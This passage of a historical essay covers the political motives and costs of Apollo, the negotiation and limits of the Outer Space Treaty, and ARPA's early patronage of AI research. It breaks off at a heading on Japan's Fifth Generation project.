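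Over that weekend, NASA and Pentagon officials wrote the recommendations that Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara signed on 8 May. Webb and McNamara listed four reasons for a space project: science, commercial or civilian use, military use and prestige. They said that the United States was not behind in the first three, but that the Soviets led in "space spectaculars", which brought prestige even when their other value was "marginal or economically unjustified". The two men recommended choosing projects for prestige and called lunar exploration "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war".

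This memorandum is unusually good evidence of motive because Webb and McNamara were advising the president in private and had no need to exaggerate the project's usefulness. They conceded that the Soviets might win, but argued that it was "better for us to get there second than not at all". A White House file at the JFK Library contains their report and a USIA study of foreign reactions to the Soviet flight, though this does not show that Kennedy relied on the study.

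Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". DPLA's *International Politics* quotes his claim that no other space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind". NASA's planners had been aiming for 1967. Robert Seamans, the agency's third-ranking official, later recalled that they chose that date partly because American leaders expected the Soviets to do something spectacular that year for the fiftieth anniversary of their revolution. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* explains that the White House accepted a later public deadline to give the agency two more years to solve problems.

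Congress approved the extra $549 million that Kennedy wanted for the first year. Together with the increase he had granted in March, this raised NASA's budget by 89%. The agency had not yet decided how to reach the Moon. In June, a committee ranked six methods and placed the one that used a separate lander third. NASA adopted that method only in 1962.

### The argument of November 1962

By late 1962 Kennedy was hearing that Apollo needed more money, and Brainerd Holmes, who ran the program, wanted about $400 million on top of that year's budget. On 19 November *Time* suggested that Webb was not fully behind the landing, and Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* names Holmes as the apparent source. Kennedy called a meeting in the Cabinet Room two days later and secretly recorded it.

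Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* begins with a long discussion of whether the money would save six months, which Webb doubted. Kennedy then asked him whether he thought the Moon landing was NASA's top priority. "No, sir, I do not," Webb answered, calling it one of several. Kennedy said the landing had to come first "for political reasons, international political reasons". He called the program "in a sense a race" and said that coming second to the Moon would be "like being second any time".

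Webb wanted the goal to be "preeminence in space", meaning leadership across science, rocketry and practical uses. One reason was that nobody knew whether people could stay healthy in long periods of weightlessness, so a president who made a landing the only goal might fail because of a problem engineers couldn't fix. Another was that the program needed the support of scientists in universities and industry, who cared more about understanding space than about a landing. Webb also thought that a powerful rocket showed what the country could do, wherever it flew.

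Kennedy replied that the government had claimed preeminence for five years "and nobody believes it". He said everybody told him that a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford made the country first in the world, "but nobody knows anything about it!" He thought an achievement could raise American standing only if ordinary people abroad noticed it and understood who had won.

Later in the meeting Kennedy said, "I'm not that interested in space," but added that space research was good and deserved "reasonable amounts of money". He said that only beating the Soviets could justify "fantastic expenditures" that were squeezing other programs. The two men disagreed less about budgets than their words suggested. Kennedy accepted any research essential to the landing, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that this covered a good deal, since nobody yet knew what the lunar surface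 was like.

Kennedy asked Webb to put his views in writing. *James E. Webb’s Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962* (Seamans, 2005) reprints the reply, in which Webb accepted that the landing had the highest priority but maintained that it would not make the country preeminent by itself.

Ten months later Kennedy was less sure of his argument. In a September 1963 recording released by the JFK Library (2011), he asked Webb why the country should "spend that kind of dough to put a man on the moon", and said that without a military use the program "does look like a stunt". According to Arab News' *New tape*, he also asked whether the landing might happen during a second term, and Webb told him it would take longer. That month he proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) describes this as perhaps the lowest point of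 his enthusiasm, so the tape may not represent his settled view. It does show that the plan was politically weak because the government had to fund it every year but would gain most of the prestige only at the end.

### The deadline and the Apollo 1 fire

NASA's managers understood the danger of hurrying. At the November meeting, Dryden said he did not want a public promise to land in 1967. NASA had scheduled 18 to 24 months for Project Mercury, its first program to put a man in space, and had needed 39. Seamans warned that a crash program could take longer than a steadier one if it ran into trouble. Webb said Gemini, the two-man program that followed Mercury, had about as tight a schedule as anyone had ever put together, with astronauts aboard the second flight. Keith Glennan, who had run NASA under Eisenhower, wrote in a memoir published by NASA (2023) that he had become concerned by 1963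 about Apollo's "crash" nature, though he admitted he was conservative by temperament.

On 27 January 1967, astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault. The hatch opened inward, and the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died before the ground crew could reach them.

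Investigators never identified the exact source of the spark. They criticized the wiring, the amount of flammable material in the cabin and NASA's assumption that the rehearsal was safe because the rocket contained no fuel. Engineers had also used pure oxygen in Mercury and Gemini because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler, so that choice did not come from the deadline.

Schedule pressure more plausibly explains why known problems went uncorrected. A NASA review in 1965 had already found serious faults in the work of North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft. NASA had chosen the company in 1961 although its evaluation board preferred a competitor. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff after the fire that they had all been too eager to keep to the schedule. He was a participant speaking in grief, but his judgment agrees with the warnings of 1962.

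Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet cosmonaut in training, had died in a similar oxygen fire in a test chamber in March 1961. The Soviet government kept the accident secret until 1986, so NASA's engineers could not learn from it.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. The next crew flew in October 1968, more than twenty months after the fire. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, with five months of the decade left. If Kennedy had publicly promised a landing in 1967, NASA would have missed the deadline or taken greater risks to meet it.

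### What Apollo cost and what Americans thought of it

In April 1961 NASA estimated that its whole program through 1970 would cost $22.3 billion if the Moon landing came after 1970, and $33.7 billion if it aimed for a landing in 1967. Part of the difference arose because a later landing would have pushed some of the spending into the following decade. Webb told Congress that the lunar program would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion. By November 1962 he was confident of staying under $20 billion, while Dryden warned that NASA's projects usually cost two or three times the first estimate.

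NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost about $25 billion, above Webb's revised figure but near the bottom of his original range. The Planetary Society, an American space advocacy group, converts the spending to about $257 billion in 2020 dollars, which would be more than $300 billion today. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. The same share of the 2025 budget would be about $300 billion.

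Americans were less willing to pay than the votes in Congress suggested. Logsdon writes that the public demanded a response to Gagarin, but when Gallup asked that spring about spending $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, 58% were opposed and 33% in favor. In *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* (2003), the historian Roger Launius found that through most of the 1960s a majority did not think Apollo was worth the cost. The exception was a poll in July 1969, the month of the landing, when 53% thought it was.

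Polls about cost are sensitive to wording, and people who hear "$40 billion" with nothing to compare it to are likely to object. Americans could also admire the astronauts while disliking the cost. Even so, the results make it hard to describe Apollo as a project that an alarmed nation demanded. Congress and the president kept it going through years of lukewarm public support, and approval became widespread only long afterward.

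Critics objected to Apollo for different reasons. Eisenhower said in 1963 that anybody who would spend $40 billion on a race to the Moon for prestige was "nuts". The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Moon-Doggle* (1964) that Apollo drew money and talent away from more pressing needs on Earth. Many space scientists thought robots could do the research for much less, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families and mule-drawn wagons to Cape Kennedy to protest the country's priorities.

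Kennedy had made much the same comparison himself. In the Cabinet Room he mentioned cancer research, and asked why the government was spending $7 million on turning salt water into fresh water and $7 billion on space. He answered that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system". Nobody can say whether Congress would have spent the money on hospitals or schools if it had canceled Apollo, since it might have spent more on weapons or cut taxes instead. This uncertainty weakens the claim that Apollo took money from the poor, but it doesn't show that prestige was worth $25 billion.

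### What kind of prestige the money bought

In *The Decision to Go to the Moon* (1970), Logsdon treats Kennedy's choice as a reasoned response to a foreign policy problem. Kennedy believed that other countries were judging the American and Soviet systems partly by their achievements in space, so he looked for a contest that mattered to those countries and that America could win. The documents of 1961 support this account of his motives very well, but they can't show whether he was right about other countries.

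In *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018), Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon compare Apollo with the enormous fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent across the Indian Ocean in the fifteenth century. Both governments spent heavily on displays with little direct military or economic return. Musgrave and Nexon argue that a leading power spends this way when it fears for its legitimacy. The displays give it symbolic capital, a recognized superiority that makes others more willing to accept its position. On this view, Gagarin's flight threatened the United States because it suggested that the Soviet system might deserve to lead.

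Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) puts more weight on expense. She applies to states the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption, in which some purchases impress others because they cost so much. Webb and McNamara came close to this idea when they wrote that achievements in space symbolize "the technological power and organizing capacity of a nation". Moscow announced only the successes among its early probes, but Apollo succeeded or failed in public, so a weak country could not have faked a Moon landing that way.

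Difficulty seems to explain Apollo's appeal better than expense alone does. The landing impressed people because no other country could do it, and it would probably have impressed them just as much at half the price. Webb boasted to Kennedy that the cost was coming down and fought contractors who wanted to spend faster, which would make little sense if the high price were the attraction.

Foreign audiences still had to learn about the achievement and connect it with something they admired. In *Operation Moonglow* (2020), the historian Teasel Muir-Harmony describes how much work American diplomats and the USIA put into this. They learned that people abroad responded better to talk of a shared human achievement than to boasts about an American victory. More than 500 million people watched the landing. That autumn the three astronauts toured 24 countries, meeting heads of government and drawing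 huge crowds.

Crowds and television audiences show interest in the Moon, but not necessarily support for the United States. In the USIA's polls after the landing, general opinion of the country improved considerably only in France. But the Vietnam War could have offset any improvement that Apollo produced.

President Nixon tried to use the enthusiasm for the Moon landing in his diplomacy. Days after it, he left on a tour of Asia and Europe that included Romania, the first state visit by an American president to a communist country during the Cold War. The landing gave him a popular subject and helped to fill the streets of Bucharest. But Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was already seeking independence from Moscow and had his own reasons to welcome an American president. The visit shows that prestige could make diplomacy easier, a more modest benefit than changing a country's allegiance.

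### The decline after the landing

NASA's budget began to fall three years before anyone walked on the Moon. Part of the decline was normal, since the agency had finished building its factories, test stands and launch pads. But NASA had no approved project of similar size to replace Apollo, and the Vietnam War and social programs were competing for the money. In 1970 the agency canceled the last three landings, although it had already built much of the hardware.

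Public interest in Apollo faded even though the later missions did far more science than Apollo 11. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* quotes a description of the players waiting for more curtain calls while "the audience drifted away". The later crews stayed on the Moon for up to three days, drove a vehicle across the surface and brought back several times as much rock. Their missions would have been the high point of a contest for knowledge, but Apollo was a race for prestige, and they repeated something the United States had already won.

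Webb had argued for broad preeminence to avoid this outcome. Kennedy's narrower goal was easier to explain and probably easier to fund, but it gave Congress a natural point to stop funding once it was met. In *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2010), Logsdon concludes that Apollo's effect on the later American space program was, on balance, negative. The program left NASA with large facilities and high expectations, but without the political conditions that had made them possible.

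Holland and Burns (2018), in *The American Space Exploration Narrative*, add that Apollo's lavish spending became a standard that made later programs look poor. They also counted themes in forty American space policy documents. References to competition with the Soviet Union fell from 21 under Eisenhower to 10 under Kennedy and 3 under Reagan, then disappeared. These are raw counts from a small selection, so they are weak evidence about any one president and don't show that Eisenhower cared about the race twice as much as Kennedy did.

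The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. By the middle of the decade, NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to about 1%.

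## How the rivals reached the Outer Space Treaty

On 27 January 1967, the day of the Apollo 1 fire, American, Soviet and British representatives signed the Outer Space Treaty at the White House. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to these rules two and a half years before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, while both were still trying to get there first, and they continued the race under the treaty.

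The negotiations had begun before Sputnik. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* recounts that in early 1957 the United States proposed international verification of space object tests. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first ICBM and preparing to launch its first satellite, refused. From 1960 to 1962 it offered to keep space peaceful only if the United States also gave up its foreign missile bases. Western governments rejected the offer because they thought it would upset the military balance. In September 1960 Eisenhower suggested applying to space the principles of the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve nations had signed the year before to keep military activity off that continent.

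### The letters of 1962

On 20 February 1962 John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth. Khrushchev congratulated Kennedy the next day and suggested that their countries pool their efforts in space. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the Apollo–Soyuz flight, Kennedy accepted at once and told reporters that the United States now had "more chips on the table".

On 7 March Kennedy proposed joint work on weather satellites, spacecraft tracking, the Earth's magnetic field and communications satellites. NASA had drawn up the list, limiting it to projects in which each country would build its own equipment and share the data. Eugene Skolnikoff, a former White House science aide, later complained that this left out any real joint development. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programs, thought the agency should propose what was possible, even if it was undramatic.

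In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) agreed to most of the list and added the rescue of spacecraft and further work on space law. But he wrote that the two countries could build spacecraft together only after general disarmament, because military and space rockets worked on the same principles. That autumn, Hugh Dryden of NASA and the Soviet academician Anatoly Blagonravov were already working under a first, modest agreement to exchange data.

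### The offer of a joint Moon expedition

According to The Space Review, Kennedy twice privately suggested cooperation in space to Khrushchev when they met in Vienna in June 1961. In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell returned from a tour of Soviet observatories with news that seemed to make cooperation more likely. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told him that robots could explore the Moon more cheaply than people, and that his scientists saw no immediate way to protect cosmonauts from solar radiation. Some Americans concluded that the Soviets had dropped out of the race. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, suspected a ploy to make the agency submit its plans to foreign scientists.

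On 18 September McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, told Kennedy that he had to choose between competing and cooperating. According to *The Partnership*, Bundy's argument for cooperating was that "the pressure comes off" and that the government could say its own crash effort had brought the Soviets around. Two days later Kennedy, who was having doubts about the cost of Apollo, asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", and proposed a joint expedition.

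Soviet diplomats in the hall seemed pleased. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, quotes the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, calling the speech "very good". But Moscow made no official reply to the offer, and the Soviet press almost ignored the speech. In late October Khrushchev said he had no plans at present to send cosmonauts to the Moon and wished the Americans success, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev No Plans to Put Soviet Astronaut on Moon*. By early November he was denying that he had given up the project.

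The proposal was in trouble at home too. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's center for human spaceflight, had said days before the speech that he trembled at the thought of joining two countries' equipment. Three days after the speech, Kennedy assured a congressman that cooperation was one more reason to press on with Apollo. In December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent.

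Khrushchev may have been more interested than he let on. *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reports his son Sergei's account that Khrushchev decided in early November 1963 to accept. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) adds that father and son had agreed that a joint program would cut costs and protect Soviet prestige, though some historians think Khrushchev saw the offer as an attempt to open up Soviet society. Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November, so nobody can say whether the decision would have held. Sergei's account is one man's recollection after more than thirty years, and Khrushchev's later actions do not support it. President Johnson renewed the offer in December. On 30 April 1964, NASA's head, James Webb, reported that the Soviets had not responded, in a letter filed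 with Bundy's *Memorandum for the President* (1964). The Soviets approved their own landing program that year.

### From a resolution to a treaty

In a less dramatic passage of the same speech, which had more effect, Kennedy agreed to negotiate a ban on putting nuclear weapons into orbit. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Soviet Union then stopped insisting that any agreement on space also deal with American bases abroad. On 19 September, the day before Kennedy spoke, Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government wanted a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

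The United States was ready to limit weapons in space. A document released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, quotes Roswell Gilpatric as saying in September 1962 that the country had no program to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. That autumn, Kennedy approved recommendations on an arms control measure for space alone, according to a memorandum from the White House aide Carl Kaysen.

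The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* shows how senior officials settled the details. Kennedy did not want anything that looked like a formal agreement, because it could cause trouble in Congress, so they chose a United Nations resolution. Secretary of State Dean Rusk called this starting "at the bottom of the ladder". The military chiefs preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons", partly because they wanted to keep the right to orbit small nuclear weapons. Rusk answered that everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons, and that the United States should stay out of the arrangement if it could not say so. The CIA's representative worried only that the Soviets might use the debate to attack spy satellites. Rusk thought the Soviets were tacitly accepting these satellites and seemed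 to be operating their own.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by acclamation on 17 October, according to the Office of the Historian. On 13 December it added a declaration of legal principles, which made countries responsible for damage their spacecraft caused and called astronauts "envoys of mankind". Neither the resolution nor the declaration was binding.

In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 landed safely on the Moon and sent back pictures, and an American lander followed in June. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, describes State Department lawyers worrying that astronauts might reach the Moon before any binding rule stopped countries from claiming territory there. Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, later recalled that the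 two sides already agreed on about 80% of the content.

The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space. The Americans quickly accepted the wider version. Two other disputes stopped the talks in August:

- *Inspection on the Moon.* The United States wanted full access to foreign bases at all times. The Soviet Union wanted visits "on a basis of reciprocity", which the Americans feared it would use to keep inspectors out.
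- *Tracking stations on Earth.* The Soviet Union demanded that any country hosting an American station give Soviet engineers the same right. Rusk warned that in that case the two powers might be the only countries to sign.

Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with the United States, opposed the Soviet demand. The Soviets also realized that it might force them to accept American stations on Soviet soil. They gave way, and in return the Americans accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits on the Moon. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 19 December. The United States Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0 in April 1967, and it came into force on 10 October.

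### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves out

The treaty has seventeen articles. These matter most for the rivalry:

| Article | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| II | No country may claim space, the Moon or any other celestial body | Whether someone who extracts minerals there may own them |
| IV, first part | No country may put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or station them anywhere in space | Conventional weapons in orbit, and missiles that only cross space |
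| IV, second part | Countries may use the Moon only for peaceful purposes, without bases, weapons tests or maneuvers | Soldiers and equipment used for peaceful exploration; military activity in orbit |
| VI | Countries answer for what their companies do in space and must authorize and supervise them | How strict the supervision must be |
| XII | Stations and vehicles on the Moon are open to visits, with reciprocity and advance notice | Satellites in orbit |
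| XVI | Any country may leave after giving a year's notice | |

The treaty did not restrict either country's main nuclear forces, because ICBM warheads cross space without entering orbit. It also permits satellites that take spy photographs, carry military communications or help aim weapons. India's delegates called it "disastrous" that the ban did not extend to conventional weapons, and Mongolia agreed, but neither country had the leverage to change the treaty.

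Nobody has the right to inspect a satellite before launch or in orbit. At the October 1963 meeting, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, explained why the United States could accept this. Countries were then launching so few satellites that 100 to 500 new objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. If the rule had allowed large numbers of nuclear-armed defense satellites, that many new objects would no longer have been a warning sign. Cyrus Vance, a senior official, told senators in 1967 that the Soviets could secretly orbit a few nuclear weapons, but that so few would not be a serious threat. American tracking therefore only had to detect violations large enough to be one.

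### The Soviet fractional-orbit bomb

Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a missile that seemed designed to get around the treaty. The fractional orbital bombardment system was a heavy ICBM that put its payload into low orbit, then used a braking rocket to bring it down on the target before it completed an orbit. The payload could approach the United States from the south, over Antarctica, while the main American warning radars faced north.

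Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the weapon in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty came into force. He said it did not break the treaty because it did not complete an orbit. This is a weak reading, since Article IV forbids countries to "place in orbit" a nuclear weapon and sets no minimum time for it to stay there. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought the system clearly violated the treaty.

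White House staff argued more convincingly that the missile would presumably carry a warhead only in wartime. An unarmed test does not put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and nobody expected the treaty to restrain either side once a nuclear war had started. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff also warned that accusations the government could not prove would damage the treaty. McNamara could be relaxed about the system because it was less accurate than an ordinary ICBM and carried a smaller bomb. The Soviets retired it in the 1980s without ever putting a warhead in orbit.

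### Why the rivals could agree

Many critics have said that the two countries gave up only what they did not want. The *Chicago Tribune* said at the time that there was nothing to gain from a military base on the Moon. The historian Walter McDougall, quoted in *The Province of All Mankind*, later called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. A bomb in orbit is hard to aim and passes over its target only at certain times, while a missile in a silo or submarine can be launched at any time.

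This explains why each side gave up little by accepting the ban, but not why the ban came when it did. Orbital bombs were no more useful in 1960, when the Soviet Union was refusing to discuss them separately. The ban also required some sacrifice from each side. The American military chiefs wanted to keep the option of orbital bombs, and the Soviets spent years on a weapon that came as close to one as the wording allowed.

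Spy satellites fit the timing of the Soviet change of position better. A country that photographs its rival from orbit has a reason to want rules that protect satellites, and by October 1963 Rusk believed that both countries were taking such photographs. The treaty did not mention military satellites, which suited them both. However, there is little direct evidence of Soviet thinking, and Rusk was only giving his impression. The Soviet change also followed the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban, which had made both governments more eager for agreements.

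Fear of losing the Moon explains why the rivals hurried to negotiate in 1966. Neither government knew who would land first, so each could see a ban on territorial claims as protection in case the other did. This fear is explicit in American documents. The Soviets were building the N1 Moon rocket and had the same reason to want a ban, but they may also have wanted the goodwill of newly independent countries, which disliked anything that resembled colonial conquest. The race helped produce the treaty because the coming landings gave the diplomats a deadline.

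Both governments also wanted credit for the agreement. Rusk told Goldberg that a quick treaty would show that the powers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War. The political scientist Everett Dolman describes the talks as a "perverse competition of who could out-cooperate whom". The historian Hal Brands sees the treaty more positively, arguing that it made later agreements on nuclear weapons easier to reach. That is plausible, but governments had other strong reasons to make those agreements.

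### Apollo–Soyuz, 1975

The two countries flew together only after the Moon race was decided. In 1969 and 1970, NASA's new head, Thomas Paine, exchanged letters with Keldysh that led to talks on compatible equipment. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a cooperation agreement that included a joint flight, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project*. Nixon, whose country had already won the race, later told a Soviet visitor that it did not matter who came first, because both would share the results.

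An Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft took off on 15 July 1975 and docked two days later, and their crews shook hands in orbit. Engineers had solved a version of the problem that worried Gilruth in 1963, but joining two complete spacecraft for a short visit is much simpler than building a Moon expedition together. The National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space* (2021) shows that a second flight was already in doubt in 1974. The Soviets ruled out a visit to their Salyut space station, and NASA questioned the value of repeating the first mission.

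The flight protected cooperation from later quarrels less well than its admirers suggest. The National Security Archive writes that even the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 seemed not to affect cooperation. But *Soviet Space Cooperation*, an account closer to the events, reported two years after the invasion that cooperation had suffered and not yet recovered. Some contacts survived, and the two countries later became partners in the International Space Station.

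### The treaty today

More than a hundred countries now belong to the treaty, and none is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The treaty has done much less to protect satellites from other weapons. China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 each destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving clouds of debris, and neither test broke Article IV.

A more direct challenge emerged in February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. They said that it was not yet in orbit and that putting it there would violate the treaty. President Vladimir Putin denied any such plan. The United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty's ban. In the April vote, thirteen members supported it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that the resolution should have covered every kind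 of weapon in space.

American officials have linked the project to a satellite that Russia launched in 2022, but they do not claim that the satellite carries a nuclear weapon. As with the fractional-orbit missile, testing the parts without a warhead would not break Article IV. Putting a small nuclear device in orbit would violate the article, because the ban covers all nuclear weapons, as Rusk had insisted in 1963.

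Two of the conditions that made the ban easy to accept have weakened since then. Companies now operate thousands of satellites, so a sudden increase in the number in orbit no longer reveals a violation. Vance's assurance that a few hidden weapons would not matter assumed that they would be aimed at the ground, but a single nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites. That makes such a weapon more tempting than the orbital bombs of the 1960s, especially for a country that depends on satellites less than its rival.

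## ARPA as a patron of AI research, from 1962 to today

Research on artificial intelligence began before Sputnik, and much of the early money was private. In September 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on machines that could simulate intelligence. The foundation gave $7,500, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public spending on computing. The Air Force paid for most of Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had running by the summer of 1956. But the field stayed small. McCarthy recalled that he and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". IBM was an early supporter of AI, but around 1960 an internal report there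 argued against broad support for the field.

ARPA became a much richer patron because it needed a new role after losing most of its space work. Jack Ruina, the first scientist to run the agency, took over in 1961. That year President Kennedy called for better command and control, the systems that leaders use to follow events and give orders. Computers were central to these systems, and ARPA could take up computing without a fight because no military service had claimed it, as the services had done with rockets. Ruina thought the Pentagon's problems depended on more basic questions in computing. In October 1962 he hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who turned part of the command-and-control group into the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO).

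### Licklider's case for man-computer symbiosis

Licklider had studied how people work with machines since the Second World War. In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", he reported tracking his working hours and finding that about 85% of what he considered thinking time went into preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and doing calculations. A computer could do that work in seconds, leaving people to set the goals, ask the questions and judge the answers. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) quote his hope that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly".

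Licklider wanted a computer that replied at once, but users in 1960 typically handed in a stack of punched cards and waited hours for a printout. Nobody could afford a large computer for each person, so many people would have to share one.

Licklider accepted that machines might eventually think better without people, but he expected the two to work together productively for a long time first. He told the Pentagon that AI would help build advanced command-and-control systems, but he gave researchers a much broader purpose.

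### How IPTO spent its money

IPTO's directors gave large, often multiyear contracts to a few research centers. The National Science Foundation had outside experts review proposals, but an IPTO program manager had to persuade only the head of the office and the head of ARPA. The agency could approve a project within weeks. Many managers were researchers on short leave from universities, so they knew the field well. They favored teams over individuals and, unlike the foundation, did not have to spread money around the country. Robert Taylor, IPTO's third director, said the aim was "an order of magnitude difference", because the military services would pay for smaller improvements.

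The centers had great freedom. Newell, who worked at Carnegie Tech, recalled telling ARPA about his plans only "in sort of general terms".

The method also invited favoritism. Roland and Shiman report that Licklider helped a former MIT colleague, Robert Fano, develop the proposal for Project MAC, IPTO's largest early project at MIT. Licklider then apparently reviewed the proposal without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to run the project. Concentrating money in a few places could also leave other universities and unfashionable ideas without funding. Roland and Shiman found few complaints about this, even among researchers outside the favored circle, most of whom thought the results justified it. But nobody knows what the universities that got nothing would have done with the money.

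IPTO's budget was $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970, while NASA at its peak spent about $16 million a day. Being small probably helped IPTO, because Ruina gave most of his attention to missile defense and left Licklider largely alone. Nobody set IPTO a deadline or a single goal like the Moon landing.

### Project MAC, Stanford, Carnegie and Shakey

ARPA spent about $25 million on Project MAC between 1963 and 1970. The project's main product was time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. In 1964 the project connected 24 terminals across the MIT campus to one machine. A later system, Multics, eventually supported 1,000 terminals, with 300 in use at once. Researchers at Bell Laboratories found Multics too complicated and wrote a simpler operating system, Unix, that spread much further. About a third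 of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives.

At Carnegie, Newell and Simon's modest program grew into a separate computer science department. Newell later wrote that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded an AI laboratory there. In 1965 IPTO gave Stanford enough money for better computers and five large team projects.

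One Stanford program, DENDRAL, applied chemists' rules to laboratory measurements to work out the likely structure of a chemical compound. NASA paid for some of the early work because it hoped to land spacecraft on other planets, and ARPA later supported the project. DENDRAL took almost ten years to develop and became a model for expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists.

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) began work on its robot Shakey after setting up an AI center in 1966. Shakey was a wheeled machine with a camera that could move between rooms and push blocks. Its planning program, STRIPS, listed the conditions each action required and the changes it would make, then searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. SRI had promised machines that could gather information in a "hostile environment", but Shakey never came close to doing this. Its planning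 and vision methods remained in use, but this did not protect SRI when its sponsors began to demand practical results.

### Vietnam and the demand for military relevance

In 1969, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over university science. Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress repealed the amendment the next year, but the Pentagon kept the policy.

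At first, some managers described the same research differently. Lawrence Roberts, then IPTO's director, recalled that his office's submissions to Congress emphasized AI's possible impact rather than its theory. But he also gave AI its own budget line, which made it easier for officials and Congress to examine. Researchers soon had to write more reports and show more tangible results.

In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a program to make computers understand continuous speech. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a quiet room and a few speakers. Carnegie's HARPY system came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had agreed on the test's details beforehand, so some of the agency's managers concluded that the program had failed.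 The agency, by then called DARPA, did not pay for the planned second stage.

The speech program still helped to produce a commercial technology. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie, used statistics on which sounds and words tend to follow one another, and ignored most of the grammar and context that other teams were trying to program. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 began selling dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Modern language models also predict likely words, though with neural networks and far more data. Dragon's dictation software came out about twenty years after DARPA ended the speech program, which suggests that five years was too short a time to judge the research.

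In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical report on AI for the British government's science research council that was especially harsh on robotics. The Pentagon set up its own panel, whose findings helped move DARPA's money away from robots and hurt SRI. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He asked every project for milestones and a measure of success.

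The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Carnegie and Stanford hardly fell in this period, which people often describe as one of deep cuts. Robotics and speech did lose heavily. The larger change was a shift from basic research to applications. IPTO spent about 60% of its budget on basic research and 40% on applications at the start of the decade, and roughly the reverse in the second half.

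### Japan's Fifth Generation as a second shock

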